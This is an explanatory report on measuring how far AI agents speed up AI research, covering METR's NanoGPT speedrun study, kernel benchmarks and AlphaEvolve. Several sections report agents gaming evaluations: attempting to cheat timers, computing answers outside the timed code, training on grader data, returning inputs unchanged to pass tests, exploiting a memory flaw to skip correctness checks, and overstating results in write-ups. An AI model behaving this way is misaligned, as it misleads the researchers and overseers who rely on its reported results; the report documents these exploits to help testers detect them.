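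This 2.3x is much closer to a compute multiplier than Anthropic's 70x, because the baseline is an expert's computing time rather than slow starting code. But it applies only to compute spent on experiments. If experiments took 30 per cent of a laboratory's compute and became 2.3 times as efficient, the multiplier for the whole laboratory would be 1.2. Even that would hold only if its researchers were working without AI advice on experiments, as the experts in the test did. Every attempt also ran one experiment at a time on one GPU, so the result shows a saving in waiting time, not that a laboratory could match its old output with fewer chips running in parallel.

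The trend also depends on the measure. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores and ignored how much compute each attempt had used, the models' results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. This is probably because scores rise slowly late in an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 97 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that reaches 100 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, even if its final score is only 101.

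Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the models depend on a clear score. On four of the problems they hid the scoring method, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four problems. The experts always had the score, and they might also have done worse without it.

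Humans still had an advantage in judging results. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

### A training method the models had not seen

None of these tests requires a new idea. In TasteVal, an AI reviewer examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Most of the experts' submissions and most of the models' better ones combined known techniques.

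*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to find their own method of improving training as much as a recent one by human researchers. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' models had never seen the paper on it, and the agents could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

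Newer models may explain some of the contrast with TasteVal. Epoch AI did not test Opus 5.5, and a few months make a large difference if multipliers double every three months. The two tests also measure different things. An agent can do well in TasteVal by using known techniques to reach a good result sooner than an expert with the same 40 GPU-hours. Epoch AI compares the size of the final gain, and known techniques evidently gave the agents only a small part of it. The 15 per cent can't be converted into a compute multiplier, because an agent stuck at 15 per cent might not reach the full gain with any amount of compute.

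The human baseline in Epoch AI's test is also much harder to beat than TasteVal's. TasteVal's baseline was the best of about three expert attempts at an assigned problem. Epoch AI's was a published method, which is a success picked out afterwards from a whole field's work, including many failed projects. Most researchers would probably also fall short if asked to match it. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI is worse than a typical researcher. It is better evidence that the tested models couldn't yet produce advances of this kind on demand, though it covers only one method.

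In an experiment described in Anthropic's essay, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent, using $18,000 of compute. They worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times as long as two people in a 40-hour week. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and defined the score, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. So agents can make large gains on an open research problem if they have a good score to aim at and many more hours than the humans.

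But missing the right idea can't fully explain the result in Epoch AI's test. Two newer models that already had information about the human method did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 but still didn't fully solve the task.

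## The NanoGPT speedrun and the cost of each one per cent gain

Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a 32.6x speedup on Anthropic's small training program, but it gained only about 1.5 per cent when METR gave it a training program that people had been speeding up for almost two years. METR estimated that skilled people would have needed about 24 hours of work for the same gain. The smaller figure is the better guide to how much agents could add to an AI laboratory's effective compute, because experts have already optimised the laboratory's code.

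### The contest

The program comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model trains on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, until its validation loss falls to 3.28. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. According to *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, the organisers chose this target to match Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants can change the model's design, the training method and the kernels. They publish the code for every record, and the next contestant starts from that code.

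*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, then hardly changed until July. By April 2026, after 82 records, it was about 82 seconds, 33x faster than in May 2024.

Much of the speedup came from catching up with published research. In an April note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it another 3.0 times faster, and new inventions another 1.6 times. The only invention among the first 20 records was Muon, a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training). A third of the later records were inventions.

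This history makes the current program a strict test. An agent that starts from slow code can get a large speedup by applying techniques it knows from its training data, but here contestants have already applied many of them. From record 19 onwards, training time fell by 57 per cent in many steps of at most 8 per cent each. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described how three Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before they took 0.6 seconds off the record, a gain of 0.7 per cent.

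Four of the first 77 records credit an AI system alongside a human. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 per cent for three of them, the last of which cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate, but found them similar to recent human contributions. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much the systems cost to run or how closely people directed them.

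### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR published a study that counts those costs. It proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. Suppose people charge $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain, and an agent has gained g(x) per cent after spending x dollars. The horizon is the value of x at which

g(x) = x / 2,500

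If an agent gains 1 per cent for its first $1,000 and nothing after that, its horizon is $2,500. Spending a budget on the agent gains more than spending it on people if the budget is between $1,000 and $2,500, but less if it is larger.

At the horizon, the agent saves nothing, because people would have charged the same for the same gain. A buyer who stops the agent at $1,000 gets progress that would have cost $2,500 from people, and so saves $1,500. METR calls this the cost saving and measures it at the point where the next dollar would buy as much progress from people as from the agent. The cost saving is closer than the horizon to the agent's economic value, but METR finds it harder to estimate and reports horizons instead.

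### What people spend on a 1 per cent gain

METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records to estimate how much human work each gain took. They recalled spending 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, for a combined gain of 9.8 per cent, or about 14.5 hours for each 1 per cent. The individual records varied widely. One took 5 hours and gained 1.3 per cent, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3 per cent.

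METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours of work behind every record from the code changes and the discussion around them. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1 per cent gain. But its total for the six records from the interviews was 37 per cent below what the contributors recalled, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. This gives about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

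The correction factor depends on six records, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. That uncertainty alone would put the price between about $1,600 and $3,900. The model's estimates for individual records were also poor. One contributor remembered spending 40 hours on a change that the model estimated had taken about 7.

The true cost is probably higher than $2,500, because METR had to leave out several kinds of work. One contributor had spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas in general. That adds 28 hours to each of their 18 records, more than the 24 hours of direct work an average record in the interviews took. The estimate also excludes work by researchers whose papers inspired some records, and by people who tried but never set one. Leaving out compute matters much less, because the two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across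 all their records, or around $300 per record, compared with about $3,500 of labour.

Before record 19, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques, each 1 per cent cut in training time cost only about $200. METR's corrected estimates put the human effort after record 19 at about $200,000 in total. Training time fell by 57 per cent over that period, which is equivalent to about 84 successive cuts of 1 per cent at $2,400 each. The cost per cut stayed roughly constant as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, although one would expect it to rise as the easy ideas ran out. The contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved while good ideas had become scarcer, and that the two effects cancelled out. METR doubts that the cost would stay this steady over a wider range.

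### What the agents achieved

METR started six AI models from record 78, set in March 2026, which trains the NanoGPT model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including GPU time and the fees for using the AI model. The agents had four machines with eight H100s each, and could run experiments in parallel and time their programs as often as they liked. METR told them to try ideas quickly and then confirm promising ones with eight training runs. It also kept the timer and the loss calculation out of their reach, because agents in earlier trials had tried to cheat.

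METR then did more than 40 re-runs of every program with a claimed improvement. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had real gains and horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5 per cent and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 had a gain of about 1 per cent and a horizon of $2,300.

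Opus 4.8's most valuable change removed about 60 of the 1,450 scheduled training steps by giving a larger share of the steps to the last stage, in which the model reads longer passages. GPT-5.5 timed the parts of each step and then rewrote the code that feeds text to the GPUs. The contest's maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the agents' ideas and described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

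The maintainer would accept roughly 70 per cent of the ideas, but these account for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes worked only because they were tuned to the exact target, such as one that stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of 3.28. Counting only acceptable changes, the gains fall to about 0.9 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. People would have produced these gains for about $2,250 and $1,250 respectively, so a run that used its whole $10,000 budget cost more than four times the human price even for the larger gain.

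Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agent software used them inefficiently. Cheaper experiments would make the agents more cost-effective but would barely change their horizons. Even if Opus 4.8 had achieved its 1.5 per cent gain at no cost, its horizon would have been 1.5 × $2,500, or $3,750. The cost saving depends much more on efficiency, and an agent that reached 1.5 per cent for $1,000 would save $2,750.

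### If human progress costs more or less

Because the human price is so uncertain, METR recalculated the two best models' horizons with prices of $1,000 and $10,000. Dividing each horizon by the price gives the agent's gain at that point.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at the horizon | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
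| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Raising the human price of each one per cent gain from $1,000 to $2,500 multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 27, while raising it from $2,500 to $10,000 multiplies it by 4.4. The model had made nearly all its progress by $3,300 of spending, so beyond that point its horizon rises almost in proportion to the human price. If including the thinking time that METR left out doubles the price from $2,500 to $5,000, the horizon is about $7,000.

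The $14,400 is more than the $10,000 budget, so METR presumably extended the curve beyond the end of the run. The order of the two models also changes, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead at the lowest price. For these reasons, the horizon is much less certain than the 1.5 per cent gain, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how long they worked.

### Why a second run adds little

If an agent can gain 1.5 per cent for less than people would charge, it might seem that running it twice would gain 3 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it wouldn't. They compare undiscovered improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, but slowly. An agent picks faster for the same money but can reach only the lowest ones, a share λ of the total. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at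 which they find apples, then

apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can.

Suppose an agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples on a tree, and on each $1,000 run it picks 90 per cent of those still within its reach. For each $1,000, people pick 20 per cent of all the apples that remain. The agent picks 36 per cent of the original apples on its first run but only 3.6 per cent on its second, while people pick 20 per cent, then 16, then 12.8. After $2,000 the agent is still ahead, by 39.6 per cent to 36, but after $3,000 people lead by 48.8 to 40. The horizon, where people overtake the agent, is about $2,300.

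A sensible buyer would stop the agent much earlier, after spending about $800, because beyond that point each dollar yields more improvement if it is spent on people. By then the agent has found 34 per cent of the available gains. People would have found the same share for about $1,830, so using the agent saves about $1,000.

In this model, people thin out low and high apples at the same rate, so earlier human work doesn't change how an agent compares with them. Agents remove mostly low apples, so their earlier work makes later agents look worse by comparison. Record 78 already included some AI-generated changes, so METR's horizons are probably a little shorter than they would be on code written only by humans. A new AI system that can reach higher finds apples its predecessors had to leave, so the model predicts that progress will jump with each release and then return to relying on human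 work until the next.

The model leaves out some things that favour agents. Cunningham and Shetty note, for example, that a human discovery can create new openings for an agent, as when a new training method comes with a dozen settings to tune. But their first estimates of what agents could do were too high, at least for this contest. In April they estimated the equivalent of a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another. METR's best horizon three months later corresponds to 22 hours of work at $150 an hour.

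If an agent is better value than people at every budget, the two curves never cross and there is no horizon to measure. METR suggests measuring such an agent by its cost in dollars for each 1 per cent gain, as it did for people. If agents were better value at every budget in every part of AI research, that would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

An agent can be worth running beyond its horizon if skilled people are scarce. jbetker calculates that a 1 per cent gain on a fleet of 4,000 GPUs is worth about $1 million, so a company that couldn't hire more experts would have good reason to spend $10,000 on an agent to get it. This holds only if a gain in the speedrun carries over to the company's own training runs.

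### From a small contest to a large laboratory

A model with 124 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and a change that helps it may not help one a thousand times larger. But some of the contest's ideas have carried over to larger models. The developers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, adopted the Muon optimiser. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says many recent improvements to his training program, nanochat, came from the speedrun. Nanochat can now train a model that beats the original GPT-2 for about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019.

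The agents' changes are less likely to carry over to other models. The maintainer thought the agents' tuning of settings would be "less useful for helping out on other models", and settings often need retuning when a model grows. A gain of 1.5 per cent in the contest could therefore give a laboratory a compute multiplier much closer to 1 than to 1.015.

Familiarity with the contest may also have helped the agents. METR first started them from record 12, set in 2024, but discarded those runs because Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named some from later records. Record 78 is recent enough that only Opus 4.8 could have been trained on later ones, and none of the models showed any knowledge of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on the contest itself, and a model trained on it would do better here than on an unfamiliar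 problem.

METR also did not test people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use AI. Agents could make the easier improvements cheaply, leaving people more time for the harder ones. METR would like to see an experiment that compares contestants with and without AI help. The help might not make contestants faster, since AI tools slowed developers down in an earlier METR trial.

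### Newer models

METR's study did not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out. Prime Intellect, which sells AI computing power, included all three in a larger test it published in August 2026. The test used another track of the speedrun, in which contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings and are scored on the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss.

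Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The starting program needed 3,290 training steps, and the best human entry 2,600. The table gives some results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at best | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run (days) |
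|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

In the first 24 hours, Fable 5 removed 280 steps and Opus 4.8 removed 110. Luck explains part of the difference, because two runs by the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that stage, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model. The gap is still large enough to suggest that METR's horizons understate what newer models can do.

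These results can't be used to calculate new horizons, because nobody has estimated the cost of human progress on this track, and a program with fewer steps can still take longer if each step is slower. The starting program was also much further from the human record than METR's starting program was, so the agents could gain a lot by rediscovering known methods. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. Most models found similar ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully, repeating borderline experiments and returning to ideas that had failed with an earlier version of the program.

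In *Prime Agent* (2026), which used the same contest, the choice of agent software changed how the models experimented but had little effect on the final records compared with the noise between runs. This is some evidence for METR's view that its inefficient software raised costs more than it limited the gains.

Agents did better when they could read other contestants' work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports an earlier trial in May, in which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had access to the latest public entries. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours on some 10,000 experiments, and Opus 4.7 lowered the record to 2,930 steps, compared with the best human result of 2,990. Staff intervened about 100 times, often only to check on progress, and the winning program combined several methods that people had just published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be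 new, neither agent improved on the starting program. By August, people had lowered the record to 2,600 steps.

On the original track, which ranks entries by training time, an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026, according to a post listed on Backlist (2026). This 3.0 per cent gain is twice what Opus 4.8 achieved in METR's test. At METR's price for human work, it would cost about $7,400. The system was cheaper than people only if Recursive spent less than that, including on failed experiments.

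## Errors that inflate a measured speedup

When METR re-ran the improvements from its speedrun study more than 40 times each, the apparent gains of two of the six models disappeared. Few published speedups are checked this thoroughly. Clocks, caches and random variation can cause errors of a few per cent, but programs that skip the work they are being timed on can inflate a speedup a hundredfold or more, and a handful of these can dominate an average.

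### Timing work on a GPU

GPUs work asynchronously, so the CPU queues a kernel and moves on without waiting for the result. If a tester stops the clock at that point, it has measured only the time taken to queue the kernel. To time the kernel itself, the tester can have the GPU record when the work starts and ends, or make the CPU wait until the GPU has finished before stopping the clock.

Launching a kernel also takes time, about 2.6 microseconds on the server in NVIDIA's *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications*. Suppose a program runs three operations that each need one microsecond of work. With three launches it takes 10.8 microseconds, and a fused version with one launch takes 5.6, a speedup of 1.9x. If the inputs are 1,000 times larger, the program takes about 3,000 microseconds and fusion still saves 5.2, so the speedup is 1.002x plus any gain from reduced memory traffic.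 The 1.9x applies only to inputs as small as those in the test. When Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged KernelBench's inputs, it therefore aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds per task on an H100.

Repeated runs can leave data in the GPU's cache that a real job might have to read from main memory. Sul and Ré (2026), in *ThunderKittens 2.0*, measured about 21 terabytes a second from the cache of Nvidia's B200, compared with 8 from its main memory. A kernel that spends its time moving data could therefore look up to 2.6 times as fast as it would be in use. AI Engineer's *AI Kernel Generation* (2025) warns against running the old program first and the new one second on the same data, because only the new one then benefits from the cache. Sul and Ré rotate through several sets of inputs, so that each set pushes earlier ones out of the cache.

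The numbers in the test matrices affect the speed. Sul and Ré found that kernels from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open matrix library, ran 100 to 150 trillion operations a second faster than their own when they used CUTLASS's timing tool. The tool rounds its inputs to whole numbers by default. Multiplying whole numbers switches fewer transistors, so the chip draws less power and is less likely to slow itself down. Sul and Ré estimate that such choices can change a result by up to 10 per cent, which is more than the 6 per cent by which AI-written kernels changed the speed of serving language models in FastKernels.

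### The luckiest of many runs

Suppose a kernel takes 100 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. If an agent times it 100 times and keeps the fastest result, it will typically record about 97.5 microseconds, because the lowest of 100 normally distributed values lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The agent can then report a speedup of 1.026x without having changed the program. The same thing happens if it writes 100 equally fast versions and times each once.

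A lucky record also hides later progress. If the agent then finds a real 1 per cent improvement, a single timing of the new version will beat 97.5 microseconds only about once in 15 tries, so the agent will probably discard it.

Taking the best of many noisy measurements can make unchanged code look faster. Claude Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a new best of 7.473 microseconds, roughly two standard deviations below its stable median. The notes that Anthropic published include the phrase "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". If the noise was normally distributed, the chance of at least one result that low in 160 runs of an unchanged program was about 97 per cent.

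The remedy is to choose the winner with one set of timings and measure its speedup with another. With 1 per cent noise and 40 fresh runs of each program, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.22 per cent, so a true gain of 1 per cent is clearly detectable. This assumes that the runs are independent, which they may not be if the chip warms up during testing. OpenXLA, a compiler project for AI chips, suggests running several short experiments spaced out in time. Some engineers prefer the minimum time to the average because interference from other programs can only slow a kernel down. Comparing minimums is fair if both programs get the same number of runs, but comparing the new program's minimum with the old one's average inflates the speedup.

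### Programs that skip the work

Scoring exploits can inflate a measured speedup far more than timing errors do. AI models have moved work outside the timed part of a program, stored answers during the correctness check for reuse in the timed run, and altered the clock. In Anthropic's training task, Claude Mythos Preview computed the result outside the timed part, which then only had to look it up. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader used and trained on it. Anthropic threw out such attempts and had people check the best scores.

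Other exploits depend on the test data. One KernelBench task is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but the standard test inputs contain no negative numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's kernel returned its input unchanged, which gave a speedup of 374x. The kernel did this only when the input had exactly the size used in the test, and otherwise computed ReLU properly. Testing other sizes would therefore not have exposed the exploit, but reversing the signs of the inputs did.

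In a talk published by AI Engineer, Natalie Serrino of Gimlet Labs describes an agent that had to write a program to limit numbers to the range from –1 to 1. All the test inputs already lay in that range, so the agent's program returned them unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 71,000x. Gimlet Labs excluded the result. The shortcut would be legitimate in an application that guaranteed such inputs, but the agent had inferred the guarantee from the test inputs.

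A flawed task can inflate a measured speedup. Three of KernelBench's sequences of operations produce zero for every input. GPT-5.5 wrote kernels that returned zeros without doing the computation, with speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Testing on hidden inputs can't catch these kernels, because their output is always correct. Zhang and colleagues removed the three tasks. Including them would have raised GPT-5.5's average speedup on the sequences from 0.85x to about 0.98x.

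### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known correction in this field concerns Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up. In February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that used language models to write and improve kernels. On 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, its kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speedup of 1.52x, and on some tasks they were more than 50 times faster. Sakana promised speedups "as high as 10—100x" in its announcement, as quoted in Import AI (2025).

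Outsiders examined the published kernels, and one found that some were bogus. Sakana then apologised. In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, it explained that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In an exploit of this kind described by Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, the kernel does nothing, but the checking program reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the original program's correct answer.

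Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, put the true gain from its AI CUDA Engineer at 10 to 100 per cent, or 1.1x to 2x, in a preliminary estimate reported by Nikkei Asia and summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tested a revised system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks. The average speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x when they excluded tasks with loopholes. They also showed that kernels with fake speedups of 50x to 120x passed KernelBench's checks.

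The errors inflated the headline figure much more than the median, because a few absurd results can't move a median far but can be the only ones quoted in a press release. In the original results, the median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34x, which falls within the range of the later estimate.

### Almost the right answer

Computers round their results at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A correctness test must therefore tolerate small differences, but if the tolerance is too wide, wrong programs pass. METR removed some KernelBench tasks because their outputs were no larger than about 0.01. A kernel that returned only zeros would pass the test for those tasks if the tolerance were 0.01.

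Too narrow a tolerance can also inflate the average speedup. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single operations that GPT-5.5 got right fell from 99 to 83 per cent, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x. The kernels were the same, but the stricter test rejected those that add up long lists of numbers, most of which were slow. A fairer standard is to calculate the answer at higher precision and require the new program to come about as close to it as the old one does.

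Lower precision is the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench. Lin and colleagues found that 6.4 per cent of all submissions did the arithmetic in a shorter number format than the task required, then converted the result back. A user may accept coarser rounding, but the baseline should then be allowed to use lower precision too.

A kernel can also be accurate only on the test inputs. GPT-5.5 wrote one that calculated a list's variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. Its error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled them.

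Code tuned to one input size is harder to judge. Another of GPT-5.5's kernels was written for exactly 64 channels of data, which let the compiler keep intermediate results in the chip's fastest storage. It ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues consider this normal engineering and keep the sizes fixed in their tests. Lange, Sun and colleagues object that testing one configuration can't identify kernels for general use. Each view is right for some uses, because the number of channels in a finished model is fixed but the length of a user's prompt varies. A test should therefore vary the sizes that will vary when the code is in use.

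Speed can depend on the data in the same way. One task multiplies the numbers in a row together, keeping a running product. The test numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the product soon becomes too small for the computer to store and rounds to zero. GPT-5.5's kernel stopped there and left the remaining answers as zeros, for a speedup of 4.3x. Zhang and colleagues classify this as an exploit, although the answers are right for all finite numbers. The speedup doesn't generalise, because the kernel can't skip any work on a row whose product never reaches zero. Their hidden inputs test only correctness and would not reveal this, so testers should also time kernels on realistic data.

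### Searches that nobody reports

Suppose a company spends $200 on each of 50 kernels. Its agent makes five of them 1.5 times faster and fails on the rest, and the company publishes only the five. Readers see a speedup of 1.5x for $200. Even if the company keeps the old version wherever the agent failed, the geometric mean speedup across all 50 kernels is 1.04x. Each success cost $2,000, including the spending on failures.

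Every measurement in that example is correct, so better timing wouldn't help. The remedy is to choose the tasks before the search and report the results for all of them. Lange, Prasad and colleagues reported a median speedup of 1.52x for the successful tasks and 1.34x for all tasks, but gave only the higher figure in their paper's summary. Bias across the whole field is harder to remove. If 20 teams try an idea and only the one that succeeds writes about it, even a complete report from that team will make the idea look better than it is.

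### What a hardware limit catches

SOL-ExecBench investigates any kernel that beats the hardware limit, and this check would have caught the fake ReLU kernel. The test input holds 1.6 billion numbers, so reading and writing them all moves 12.9 gigabytes. That takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 that Zhang and colleagues used. A real 374x speedup would therefore have needed a baseline of at least a second, but PyTorch takes about 7 milliseconds for KernelBench's ReLU task even on the older H100. The check can also expose timers that stop too early, stored answers and warm caches if the false time falls below the limit.

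Checking a running time against the hardware's theoretical minimum misses errors that leave the time physically possible. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates that multiplying two 16-bit matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes at least 0.138 milliseconds on an H100. Suppose a good kernel takes 0.185 milliseconds, and an agent secretly switches to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak rate. If the new kernel reaches 60 per cent of the higher peak, it takes 0.116 milliseconds, which is below the 16-bit minimum, and fails the check. If it reaches only 45 per cent, it takes 0.154 milliseconds and passes, with a false speedup of 1.2x. The check also misses weak baselines, lucky timings, over-specialised code and unpublished failures.

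It also doesn't detect wrong answers that take a plausible time to compute. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel for hinge loss, a measure of a classifier's errors, that ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel read all the data but matched the predictions with the wrong labels. The task averages the errors over a billion random pairs, so the result was almost the same as the correct one, and the kernel also passed all the hidden tests.

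Zhang and colleagues found that kernel by having two AI models review the 453 fast kernels that had survived their other checks. Both models flagged six, and the researchers confirmed four as exploits. One model alone flagged eight more that used incorrect algebra but gave answers that happened to fall within the tolerance, so the number of flawed kernels was probably closer to 12 than to 4.

### A protocol for measuring speedups

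No single check covers all these errors, but a tester can combine them:

1. Choose the baseline before the search begins. It should be the fastest program that a user could already run, at the same precision. Gimlet Labs compares each kernel with PyTorch's eager mode or its compiler, whichever is faster.
2. Hide some of the test inputs from the agent, including negative, very large and very small numbers and a realistic range of sizes. Test the checker too, as Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* does by giving it correct, broken and deliberately deceptive kernels.
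3. Time the winner and the baseline again from scratch, on identical inputs. Sul and Ré use 500 warm-up runs to let the chip's power draw settle, then average 100 timed runs, and let the chip cool before testing the next kernel. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* also reports the average of 100 samples, not the best one.
4. Calculate the hardware limit, and investigate any result below it or suspiciously close to it.
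5. Have a person read the code behind the highest scores. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends this even after every automated check, because models keep finding new exploits.
6. Publish the result for every task, including failures and slowdowns, with the number of attempts and the cost of the whole search.

Benchmark developers have begun to add such protections to their rules. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Ascend AI chips, checks that the submitted kernel performs the computation itself rather than passing it to an existing library or the main processor.

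*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) goes further and runs each kernel inside the software that serves a complete model. It measures the model's response speed and accuracy, and keeps the timer in a separate process that the kernel can't reach. If a kernel returns stale or invented results, the model's answers soon get worse. But this test is less sensitive than testing the kernel alone. If a kernel takes 5 per cent of the running time and becomes 20 per cent faster, the whole model speeds up by less than 1 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from noise. A rare wrong answer may also leave the accuracy score unchanged. The test therefore works best alongside separate tests of the kernel.

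## What happened when AI-written optimisations went into production

Companies have run AI-written optimisations in their data centres since at least the spring of 2024. The gains they report range from 0.7 per cent to 17x, largely because the figures measure different things. Some give the speed of one kernel, some give the output of a whole service, and a few give the effect as a share of the company's whole fleet of computers. Fleet-wide figures are the most useful because they translate directly into a compute multiplier.

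### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

The clearest fleet-wide figure comes from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built by Google DeepMind. It keeps a pool of programs, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to them, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how an early version of the agent improved Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres.

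A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half its processor cores are idle. Engineers call such idle capacity "stranded". AlphaEvolve had to write a better rule for choosing among the machines that could run a job. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The rule gives each machine the score

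−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule avoids using up one resource much faster than the other. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.6, because the job would leave it with 48 gigabytes of memory and only one core to use them.

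Google used AlphaEvolve to develop the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen. The rule beat the existing one, so Google rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the roll-out agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

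A recovery of 0.7 per cent is a compute multiplier of about 1.007. The gain probably applies mostly to ordinary servers rather than AI chips, since the rule is based only on processor capacity and memory.

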